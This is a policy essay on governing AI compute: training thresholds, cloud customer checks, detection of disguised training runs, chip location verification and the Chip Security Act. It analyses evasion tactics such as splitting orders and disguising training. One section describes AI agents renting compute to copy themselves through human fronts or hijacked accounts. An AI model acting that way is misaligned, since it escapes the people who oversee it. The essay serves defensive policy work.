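*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the training-compute laws and found that none imposes duties on inference, the running of finished models. The US remote-access rule, which came out two months later, covers inference because it counts computing capacity however the customer uses it. The only exemption is for chips used solely to recommend products or content.

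### What a fixed number misses

Better algorithms reduce the computing a developer needs for a given result. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, in two years it would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the slow rate, or about 14 months' work for the 758 chips. At the fast rate it would take less than 3 × 10²² FLOP, and the same chips would finish in 26 hours. This range is too wide for anyone to write a sensible schedule of future thresholds into a law.

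Restricting compute could in principle slow algorithmic progress too, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) looked at 36 innovations behind two leading open models and concluded that this effect would probably be small. About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100s.

Developers can also start from someone else's model. Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and gains much of its ability with relatively little compute. The EU partly addresses this by giving a company that modifies a model a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original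 training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. If the company can't find out the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ instead. A typical fine-tune falls far below either level, so the rule will apply mostly to major retraining.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to recognise. The model attempts many tasks, and the developer's software scores the attempts and adjusts the model based on the scores. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which look from outside like a finished model answering questions. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the chips need to exchange updates less often than in ordinary training, so a developer can spread the work over several sites. A provider looking for one large, busy cluster might miss it. Counting chip-hours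 still works because it does not require the provider to know what the chips are doing.

A more basic problem for training thresholds is that a model often does better when it uses more compute to run, either by reasoning at length or by trying many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way. These figures are illustrative, not measured. At the lower figure, 758 H100s could complete the training in 39 days.

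*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a combined score, the weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This score would rank models better than training compute alone, but its drawbacks as a legal trigger are that somebody has to choose the weights and that a developer cannot know before release how much compute people will use to run the model. A capacity threshold is cruder but easier to apply. Anyone who compensates for a small training run by running the model on a huge scale needs thousands of chips, which the provider can count, though the threshold would still miss someone who needs only a few good answers.

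### Splitting the work

A published threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by spreading deposits over several days or accounts, which is called structuring. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986 and widened the offence in 2001. Splitting money to avoid the report is illegal even if the money was legally obtained. Banks must also add together the transactions they know one person has made in a day, and report suspicious patterns below the limit.

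A compute scheme could use all three measures by forbidding customers to split work to avoid a check, requiring each provider to add up usage across accounts with the same owner, and asking for reports on customers who repeatedly stop just short of the threshold. The ban would need a test of intent, since a start-up may rent from three clouds only because none of them has enough chips. A provider can add up only the usage it sees, so catching a customer who splits a project among several providers depends on those providers sharing data with each other or with the government.

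The US rule addresses one kind of splitting by adding together the capacity of "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites connected so that they work as a single pool. A training run that constantly passes data between two sites would probably link them. Running separate experiments or copies of a finished model at each site might not, in which case a customer could hold 700 H100s at each of several sites without reaching the limit at any of them.

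Large training runs are harder to split than bank deposits because developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections, though reinforcement learning has made such clusters less important. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it. Frontier models take orders of magnitude more compute than other AI work, and few developers can afford to train them.

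### Revising the threshold

Revising a threshold can matter a great deal. The European Commission's draft guidelines set one EU figure at 10²², and the final version of July 2025 raised it tenfold to 10²³, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Even at the higher figure, Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, The Stack reported. For the guidelines, the Commission drew on a public consultation and a pool of outside experts convened by its Joint Research Centre from September 2024 to June 2025 (JRC, 2025). The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ figure without a new law.

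No single group has all the data for such a review. Cloud providers can report how many customers are at each level of use without naming them. Developers know how much compute their models took and how the models performed in safety tests, and would have to disclose this in confidence. Government or independent testers should examine some models that fall just below the threshold, because providers and developers have little reason to do so. Companies will usually want a higher threshold, so officials should request the same data at every review, not only when a firm complains.

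Egan and Heim called for regular review without fixing an interval. If the estimates of algorithmic progress are right, a threshold reviewed once a year could be out of date by a factor of 3 to 60. Reviewing it every six months would cut that to a factor of about 2 to 8. Twice a year seems a reasonable minimum, with a power to act sooner if a small model turns out to be dangerous.

Officials have the clearest reason to lower a threshold when a model trained below it matches the dangerous abilities of models above it. They might also lower it if customers cluster just under the line. They might raise it if the reports keep leading to nothing, or if defences improve so that the models just above the line no longer pose much danger. Egan and Heim give the similar reason that society may get better at managing what AI can do.

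Growth in the number of large customers is a weaker reason to raise the threshold. As developers spend more on compute, a fixed threshold covers more of them each year, and the agency may want to raise it to keep its workload manageable. But better algorithms are making models below the threshold more capable, so raising it leaves out more of the models the scheme was meant to find. It would be better to add a second tier, with full checks above a new, higher threshold and a short report for models between the old threshold and the new one.

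### Whether compute is the right trigger at all

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who rejects fixed compute thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A large model may be harmless, while a small one trained on biological data may be harmful.

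Defenders reply that a threshold only selects whom to examine. Egan and Heim treat chip-hours as a first indicator that prompts further questions. A provider can count chips before training starts, when there is no model yet for a regulator to test, and the count is hard to fake. Under the EU Act, a developer above the threshold can still try to show that its model is safe enough to be exempted from the extra duties.

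This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since an unnecessary check costs little compared with a large training run. It does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody would check. To catch those, a scheme needs another trigger for review, such as the Commission's power to designate a model regardless of its compute, or tips from researchers and whistleblowers.

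The reply also applies less well to the US limit. Crossing 12 million TPP triggers a licence requirement, and a company that cannot get the licence loses the business. An error in that number does far more harm than an error in a reporting threshold, which only triggers a closer look, so BIS needs better evidence for it. The best defence of the limit is that the rule selects customers by where they or their parent companies are headquartered, and uses compute only to exclude the small ones.

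## Writing the customer checks that cloud providers carry out

Once an order crosses the threshold, the provider has to find out who the customer is and what it wants the chips for. Egan and Heim took most of their checks from banking, but a cloud company normally can't see what its customer computes the way a bank can see where its customer's money goes.

Tamarind AI, an invented customer, wants 2,000 H100s for a year and has ordered them through a reseller. It registered four months ago in a country under no US restrictions, and its parent is a holding company, unknown to the provider, in another country. The order comes to about 32 million TPP, more than two and a half times the US limit. But at 40 per cent utilisation the chips would perform only about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the year, so the provider would not check Tamarind under a scheme with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

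### Identifying the company and verifying its papers

An American bank asks a new business customer for its name, address and tax or registration number, and compares them with documents or independent databases. Egan and Heim propose that compute providers also collect the company's governing documents and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For owners and key staff, the provider would need dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and official identity numbers. It would then check this information against government registries at home and abroad. Most customers should have the information ready, because their banks ask for much of it.

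Tamarind would probably pass this step in an afternoon. Its certificate of incorporation is genuine, which proves that the company exists but not who is behind it. If the registry listed different directors, the provider would have to ask why. A forged certificate would be grounds for a report.

The reseller is a bigger problem, because the provider's contract may be with the reseller alone. A US bank may rely on another financial firm's identity checks only if that firm has its own anti-money-laundering duties and a federal regulator. Most compute resellers have no such regulator. Allison and Triolo note that BIS's 2024 proposal also covered resellers. A workable rule would bar the provider from switching on the chips until it has a file on Tamarind itself, no matter who collected the documents.

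### Tracing the owners

Egan and Heim use FinCEN's definition of a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. The control test matters because five partners with 20 per cent each would all fall below the ownership threshold.

Until February 2026, FinCEN required banks to repeat this check whenever a business customer opened another account. Banks must now check the owners when the customer opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier answers, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants 'exceptive relief' from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). A compute scheme could copy this, so that a known customer can add chips without resubmitting the same passports. A large increase in the order should still trigger a new check.

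A cloud company also has to find out where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, because export controls depend on it. Banks' ownership rules don't require this, and a list of individual shareholders may not show it. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of company owners would help, but FinCEN exempted American companies from it in March 2025, and it never covered most foreign ones. For a customer like Tamarind, the provider may need to do what banks call enhanced due diligence, which Heim and colleagues say can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. The provider can afford one, since Tamarind's order is worth about $88 million at $5 per chip-hour, a 2023 price.

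If Tamarind says that its parent manages a wealthy family's money but won't name the family, the provider should not go ahead on that answer. The remote-access rule already takes this approach with chip suppliers. They must treat it as a warning sign if a data centre can't or won't give enough information about its customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

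### Asking the purpose

Banks ask what a business does and what payments it expects, mainly so they can notice later if the account is used differently. Egan and Heim want compute customers to give a similar high-level statement, including details of anyone they will sublet the chips to. Allison and Triolo expected providers to rely on customers' own reports of how they train and test their models and whether hackers have broken in.

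The order itself is better evidence of whether a customer plans to train a model or only run one. In a 2023 submission to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan point out that training needs many chips on fast connections. A company that only runs a finished model can spread copies over several data centres and needs fast connections only within small groups of chips.

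Tamarind says it will run a translation service, yet it wants all 2,000 chips on one high-speed network. There may be an innocent reason, for example that the provider only sells its newest chips that way. An engineer could find out by asking which model Tamarind will run, how many users it expects and why it needs the network.

### Scoring the risk and deciding

Banks sort customers by risk and investigate the riskier ones further. Egan and Heim suggest a long list of factors for assessing compute customers. Some are close to conclusive, such as a match with a US sanctions list or with the Entity List, which names organisations that face special export restrictions. Weak ones include internet addresses in a country of concern, which a customer can easily disguise, and a director's current post at a research institution there, which may mean nothing. A score that added up such ties would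 flag many honest companies founded by Chinese emigrants. It would be fairer for providers to ask questions when they find weak signs, and to require evidence of ownership, control or funding before refusing a customer.

The table shows how a provider might treat Tamarind's possible answers.

| Question | Settles the matter | Calls for more questions | Leads to a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the company? | Registry and documents agree | Directors' names differ from the registry | Forged papers |
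| Who owns it? | Named owners and a parent in an unrestricted country, confirmed independently | A holding company that won't name its owners | A hidden parent on the Entity List |
| Who is paying? | Audited accounts or a known investor | A loan from a firm with no clear business | Money from a sanctioned company |
| What are the chips for? | A plan that fits the size and layout of the order | A translation service that needs one huge cluster | A false account of who will use the chips |

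Tamarind falls in the middle column because of its unnamed family. The provider could let it start on 700 chips, which is below the US limit, and release the rest once it has the answers. This partly addresses the industry's complaint about delay, but it gives an unknown company 700 chips in the meantime. If the provider never gets the answers, it should refuse the larger order and report the attempt, since Tamarind could otherwise take the same story to a competitor. An honest company also needs a way to appeal to someone other than the salesperson who turned it down.

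### Watching, keeping records and reporting

Banks watch accounts for payments that don't fit what they know about the customer. Egan and Heim would similarly have providers look for contracts that grow beyond the stated project and patterns of use that don't match the stated purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the remote-access rule also applies when a data centre later changes how it uses its chips, so a check at sign-up is not enough under current US law either.

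American banks keep identity records for five years after an account closes. Egan and Heim want providers to record when they grant or refuse compute above the threshold. Investigators would mostly need the ownership file, the cluster's layout and daily totals of chip-hours. Providers would have little reason to keep detailed network logs for years, and the logs could do harm if stolen.

A bank that suspects a crime normally has 30 days to file a report. It may not tell the customer, and the law protects it from being sued over the report. Financial firms file more than four million of these reports a year in the United States, partly because they fear punishment for missing something. A compute scheme would have far fewer customers to report on, but providers would need the same legal protection and a way to report customers without violating the Stored Communications Act. Egan and Heim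 propose that the government define the high-risk profiles, so providers don't have to guess what counts as suspicious. Keeping some of the details confidential would be wise, because a front company could use a fully published profile to avoid detection.

### What a provider can learn without reading the customer's data

Besides the type and number of chips and the hours of use, a provider can look at network traffic. Heim and Egan point out that a training run exchanges little data with the internet, whereas a service for the public sends a steady flow of small messages to many addresses and usually gets quieter at night. If Tamarind's chips work at full speed day and night and send out almost no data, Tamarind probably isn't running a translation service.

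Confidential computing hides the content of the work but not these signs. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and an operator with enough access could then read it. Confidential computing decrypts the data only inside a protected part of the hardware that the operator can't look into. The operator still supplies the chips, power and network, so it can measure how much of each the customer uses. The hardware can also sign a statement about which software it is running. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could one day use this to prove which model it runs, or what kind of data it trained on, without revealing the model or the data.

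Three studies from 2026 tried to recognise training from physical measurements. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, 421 of them disguised. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, missing about 1 per cent of training and wrongly flagging about 3 per cent of everything else. It works partly because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it.

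They then played attacker and defender for five rounds. The detector caught only 43 to 87 per cent of the training when the attacker had studied it and used a new disguise. When training was spread over several chips, it caught at least 99.6 per cent, even if the disguise was new. That is encouraging because a large run needs many chips, but the biggest machine in the study had eight.

A 3 per cent false-alarm rate is too high for a provider to act on single alerts. The software judged 30-second stretches, and a month contains 86,400 of them, so an honest customer could set off about 2,600 false alarms a month. The provider would have to look for patterns that last for hours or days. It would also need readings it can trust, but large customers often rent whole machines and install their own operating system, so the readings may pass through software that the customer controls.

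An external sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. From 930 five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. A detector that had not been trained on the disguise still caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of them. Under the fourth, which hides small updates among ordinary inference, it caught 48 to 88 per cent. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 per cent, but they had designed the rule for that disguise, so a new disguise might escape detection more often.

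A probe on every chip would be expensive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter for a whole facility would be enough. In large training runs, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls rhythmically. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with 1 per cent false alarms. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs, with 0.1 per cent false alarms. In small-scale tests, the disguise increased the compute needed for training by 93 to 267 per cent, so a three-month run would take roughly six to eleven months on the same chips.

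These last detection rates come from simulated power data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. None of the three studies tested a working cluster of thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two converge. The methods are good enough to justify calling Tamarind but not cutting it off. If Tamarind says it has started training its own model, the provider can update the file and score the risk again. If it insists that it is only translating, the provider can report the discrepancy.

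### Customers who use several providers

If Tamarind had instead rented 700 H100s from each of three providers, all three would have seen a customer below the US limit.

American antitrust law lets competitors share some information, but sharing details such as prices, sales volumes and customer lists is risky because rivals could use them to fix prices or divide up the market. Egan and Heim find the antitrust agencies' guidance on sharing cyber-threat information encouraging. But a threat report usually describes malicious software, whereas a compute scheme would have to share who buys from whom and how much, which is much closer to the details that raise antitrust concerns. Banks have a specific statute that lets them share suspicions about money laundering without being sued by the customer, and compute providers would be safest with a similar one.

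Heim and Egan suggest that each provider tell the government every six months how much compute it has contracted to each part of the world. Providers would learn nothing about their rivals. The government could spot a surge of small orders from one country in these totals, but could not identify Tamarind from them. It could also ask providers for the names of customers near the threshold, but it would then hold a list of customers who have done nothing wrong.

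For customers near the threshold, Heim and Egan suggest that providers share information through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. In one common version, both providers use the same public formula to turn each customer's registration number into a large number, x. The first provider raises each x to a secret power, a, in a form of arithmetic that nobody can feasibly reverse, and sends the results to the second. The second provider raises them to its own secret power, b, and returns them as xᵃᵇ. It also sends its customers' numbers raised to the power b, and the first provider raises those to the power a. The order of the two powers makes no difference, so a customer on both lists produces the same final number twice. The first provider learns which of its customers match, but it can't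 identify the second provider's other customers from their numbers.

The method works only if Tamarind uses the same registration number everywhere. If it orders through three subsidiaries, the providers have to compare the numbers of the ultimate parents, and identifying those parents is the hardest step of the check. A dishonest provider could also add companies it doesn't serve to its list to find out whether they are a rival's customers, so someone has to audit the lists. The basic version reveals only that the providers have a customer in common, so they need a further step to add up that customer's chips.

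### Privacy, civil liberties and small providers

Providers can use the methods above without reading anyone's code or data, as defenders of customer checks say, but records about use can be sensitive too. A rival could learn from them when a company started its biggest training run. Physical sensors can reveal even more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier experiments in which researchers used similar signals to recover a model's design and internal values. Once-a-second readings or a meter for the whole building probably reveal much less than a probe that takes ten million samples a second, so a scheme should use the coarsest measurement that is enough for its purpose.

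Civil-liberties groups also have reason to worry about the people whose details are in the files. Under Egan and Heim's list, a cloud company would collect the home address and birthplace of every beneficial owner, and a government that can define a "high-risk" customer could later add political groups or foreign journalists to the definition. The best protection is a high threshold for the checks, because hardly any individual, newspaper or campaign group rents thousands of AI chips. The law can also help by limiting what officials may use the files for and requiring them to publish the number of reports and refusals. Foreign customers may still distrust the arrangement, as Allison and Triolo noted that Europeans had not forgotten the 2013 revelations of US mass surveillance.

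Heim and Egan gave a similar answer on cost. They assumed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which only a few companies would cross, using clusters of tens of thousands of chips from providers that could afford the checks. Anyone who wanted more than about 512 chips in 2023 usually had to negotiate with the provider anyway. Their argument is less convincing at the US limit of 758 H100s, because many smaller neoclouds can fill an order of that size and few of them have staff who can trace a holding company across several countries. Governments could let an accredited firm check a customer once and issue a certificate that any provider may accept. Small providers would then avoid most of the work, and honest customers would not have to repeat the checks, but a mistake by the accredited firm would affect every provider that accepted the certificate.

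### Companies that use their own data centres

All these checks assume that the cloud provider and the customer are separate parties. If Google trains a model on its own chips, checking identity and ownership is pointless, and nobody outside the company checks the purpose and use. Egan and Heim left this gap for further research, but suggested that large technology companies might keep the same records on their own use as on a customer's. They thought the government would probably need new legal authority to require this. Heim and colleagues add that a company should not be able to escape the rules by labelling its use internal.

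A company could falsify the records it keeps about itself, so somebody else has to check them. An auditor could compare them with the company's chip purchases and electricity bills. The facility meter that Kimpson and colleagues designed suits this case well because the inspector owns it and does not have to trust the operator. On-chip readings are less suitable because, according to Rahman and Tajdari, an operator who controls all the software could forge them unless the hardware protects both the readings and their path to the inspector.

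An inspector would learn little from a meter at a leading AI laboratory, which trains models openly and all the time. The inspector would want to know how large each training run is and which safety tests the company has done, and finding this out would require the company's internal records and staff who are free to talk. The meter would be more useful at a site that the company has declared to be for inference only.

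### AI agents that rent compute for themselves

Egan and Heim say an AI model might seek more compute, for instance to copy itself as a computer worm does. They want providers to confirm that every customer is a legitimate legal entity.

This would probably work for a while above the threshold. An agent that wanted 2,000 chips would need a registered company with named owners and a source of money, and would have to get through a conversation with the sales team. But it could still pay someone to act as its front, or trick them into it, and the provider would then face the same problem as with Tamarind's hidden parent.

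But an agent doesn't need 2,000 chips to keep running. If one copy of a leading model takes 36 chips, about 20 copies fit below a limit of 758 H100s, and a smaller model needs far fewer. An agent could also take over the account of a customer that had passed every check. Heim and colleagues found that providers can't yet recognise and shut down a worm-like AI without looking at the customer's code or data. Light identity checks on small accounts would make it harder for an agent to sign up under an invented name. The defences that providers already use against ordinary fraud work better against stolen accounts. They include spending limits, alerts about unusual use and a call to a named person before a large new order goes through.

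## Building location checks with chip makers

Customer checks depend on a provider that acknowledges having the chips. If a reseller has moved a rack of servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen, no provider is there to verify customers' identities, and the export records still show the rack in Malaysia. A location check could reveal the move. Governments can't build one without the chip makers, because the chip itself has to respond to the check, and only its maker controls its low-level software and can confirm which cryptographic key belongs to which chip.

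### Timing a reply

Satellite positioning won't work, because its signals don't get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Most proposals time a message instead. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, set out the idea for AI chips. The check has four steps:

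1. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and uses the maker's records to confirm which chip signed.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the message could have covered.

The number has to be new each time. Otherwise the owner could have the chip sign answers in advance in Malaysia, leave them on an ordinary computer there, and ship the chip to China.

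The conversion in the last step is simple:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 100 km. If a landmark server in Johor, in southern Malaysia, gets a chip's reply over fibre in five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km. A reply over fibre from Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio is faster, at about 300,000 km per second, so a cautious scheme would use the radio speed, which gives a limit of 750 km for a five-millisecond reply.

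Real replies are slower than the formula assumes, since cables take detours and network equipment delays messages. The server can deal with most of this by asking many times and keeping the fastest reply. The chip's signing time is a harder problem. If signing took 20 milliseconds, the reply from Johor would arrive after 25, and the limit would grow to 2,500 km. The server can subtract the signing time, but only if it knows the shortest time the chip could take to sign. The chip maker is the obvious party to measure that.

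A chip's owner can delay its reply to a location check but can't make it arrive sooner. If a computer in Johor passed the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen and waited for the answer, the extra 26 milliseconds would reveal the relay. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that deliberate delay only widens the area where the chip could be and is itself a warning sign.

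Estimates of how accurately the checks can locate a chip vary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond in fibre. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, says about 50 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles, which the foundation considers enough to identify the country almost every time.

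Half the results are worse than the median, and the country is harder to identify near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply over fibre in under 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out. An owner can also shift an estimate of a chip's most likely position by delaying some replies more than others. The chip's greatest possible distance from the server is more reliable, and it is all an export-control officer needs in a place like Johor.

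### What a good reply proves

A fast, correctly signed reply proves that a particular chip was switched on and within a certain distance of the server at that moment. It doesn't identify the user or the building. If a Chinese company rents chips in Johor over the internet, the chips pass every location check, and only customer checks can find the company. With a margin of 20 miles, the server can't reliably distinguish between two neighbouring data centres, or between a chip in Johor and one across the strait in Singapore.

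A chip that is switched off or still in a crate can't respond to a location check, and many chips disappear while they are in crates. Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher, told Transformer that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and vanishes. Those chips would never send a first reply. If the seller expected one within, say, 30 days of delivery, it would at least learn by then that a shipment of 10,000 chips was missing, while it still had a recent address and payment records to give investigators.

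A more technical weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A computer in Johor could then use the key to answer location checks while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics, and they matched chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. If every chip has a different key, a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for each one, which is probably practical for a few chips but slow for thousands.

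Even with these gaps, a timed reply is much better evidence of location than an internet address. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Sending these chips to China requires a US licence. Lava cautioned that the traffic might only have been routed through China while the hardware was elsewhere. A signed reply to a server in Hong Kong within two milliseconds would have settled the question by placing the chips within 300 km of the server, even if the signal had travelled by radio.

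### How Nvidia's tool became compulsory

Nvidia built a location feature before any law required one. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it in December 2025 as an optional software update that estimated a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The company presented the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way for data-centre operators to look after their equipment. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it.

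The software collects more than location. A program that the customer installs on its own servers records power draw, temperature, memory use, how busy each chip is, and the state of the connections between chips. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* also lists hardware faults. Rahman and Tajdari used several of the same readings to recognise AI training, so a tool that operators install to show where their chips are could also reveal something about how their customers use them.

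The program sends these readings to a service in Nvidia's cloud, where the operator views them. Reports differ on how much Nvidia sees. Jacobs wrote that the company can see if its chips are somewhere they are not allowed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Both could be true if the customer's settings or contract determine what Nvidia's staff may look at. A customer would want those limits in writing before installing the program.

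By November 2026, according to the same report, computing providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partnership was voluntary, but it brings Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its scarce chips, so providers had some incentive to enrol. It was unclear whether existing partners also had to enrol.

On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States. The announcement came three days before its chief executive was due to testify in the Senate about export controls. Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites to confirm that the chips are still there, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a partner firm with a hub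 in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US compliance rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers, but that he would gladly install the tool if it helped them get approved for chips.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. A month earlier, it told Tom's Hardware that tens of millions of its chips were in service in approved countries (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). If that means at least 20 million, the tool covers about half a per cent of them or less. The share of data-centre chips may be higher, because Nvidia did not say whether the larger figure includes gaming cards.

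The announcement left out most of what a regulator would need to judge the scheme. Voltgrid News found no start date, no list of the chips covered, and no stated consequences for operators that refuse. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS will get the data only during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* likewise found no penalties or enforcement procedure.

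Fleet Intelligence relies on a signed record of each chip's identity, generated by the chip itself. Nvidia says it supports this feature only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, the chip in the Russian resale case and many others, is from an earlier generation. Unless Nvidia extends the feature to the H100, the requirement will do little about the H100s already abroad, though these lose value each year as better chips come out.

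### The Chip Security Act

Meanwhile, Congress had been working on a legal requirement for chip security. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a version in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original text would require advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, which could include regular check-ins with a server. It would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The deadline was 180 days after the bill became law. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location checks.

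That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other trade groups in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider. They called the tracking requirements burdensome and wanted a full review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill again, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The committee approved a revised version later that month by 42 votes to 0, shortly after prosecutors brought the Super Micro charges. ZDNet Korea, citing Bloomberg, reported that the bill kept its requirements light out of concern for the burden on companies. It did not require any particular tracking technology or a remote shut-off, and it let companies count existing security practices as a chip security mechanism. After consulting other agencies, the Commerce Department could also waive some of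 the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, quotes the committee's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The committee's text doubled the deadline to a year and required the mechanism to work only "to the maximum extent practicable" with techniques feasible when the bill became law. The Commerce Department would choose among about four options, including on-site audits or inventories, and any one of them would be enough. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadline. That is plausible because the revisions closely match the complaints, but the sponsors may also have wanted a unanimous vote.

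The revised text also says that it may not be read as requiring a mechanism that impairs the chip, such as a kill switch (a way to disable it remotely) or geofencing (making it stop working outside an approved area). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the bill therefore "explicitly forbids" such features, but the words it quotes only stop the Commerce Department from requiring them under this law, not chip makers from adding them.

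Senators then put a companion version into their annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, approved it on 3 December 2026. Eastland reports for Bloomberg that the measure is now set to go into the final defence package with minimal changes, alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales to China. The location measure would make the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

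As of 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act is not law. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it, and the White House can press for changes before then. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law soon. Because of the word "or" in the measure, a company might then comply by keeping good inventory records, without ever timing a reply. The Commerce Department will decide in its rules whether that is enough.

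### Whether it can be done, and at what price

Later events have weakened the claim that location checks are infeasible. Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced it would require a location tool for a large group of its customers.

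Whether location checks are feasible still depends on the chip. Researchers have demonstrated timed replies on H100s, and James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, says Nvidia's own documentation shows that the necessary key is already in the processor. If he is right, Nvidia's decision to limit signed statements to newer chips is at least partly a choice about which products to support. Critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that big changes to a chip's design take two to three years. That is a good argument against requiring new hardware, but a weaker one against requiring a software update, which IAPS thought might take as little as six months. A regulator could narrow the dispute by asking Nvidia for a written answer and a demonstration on each generation of chip.

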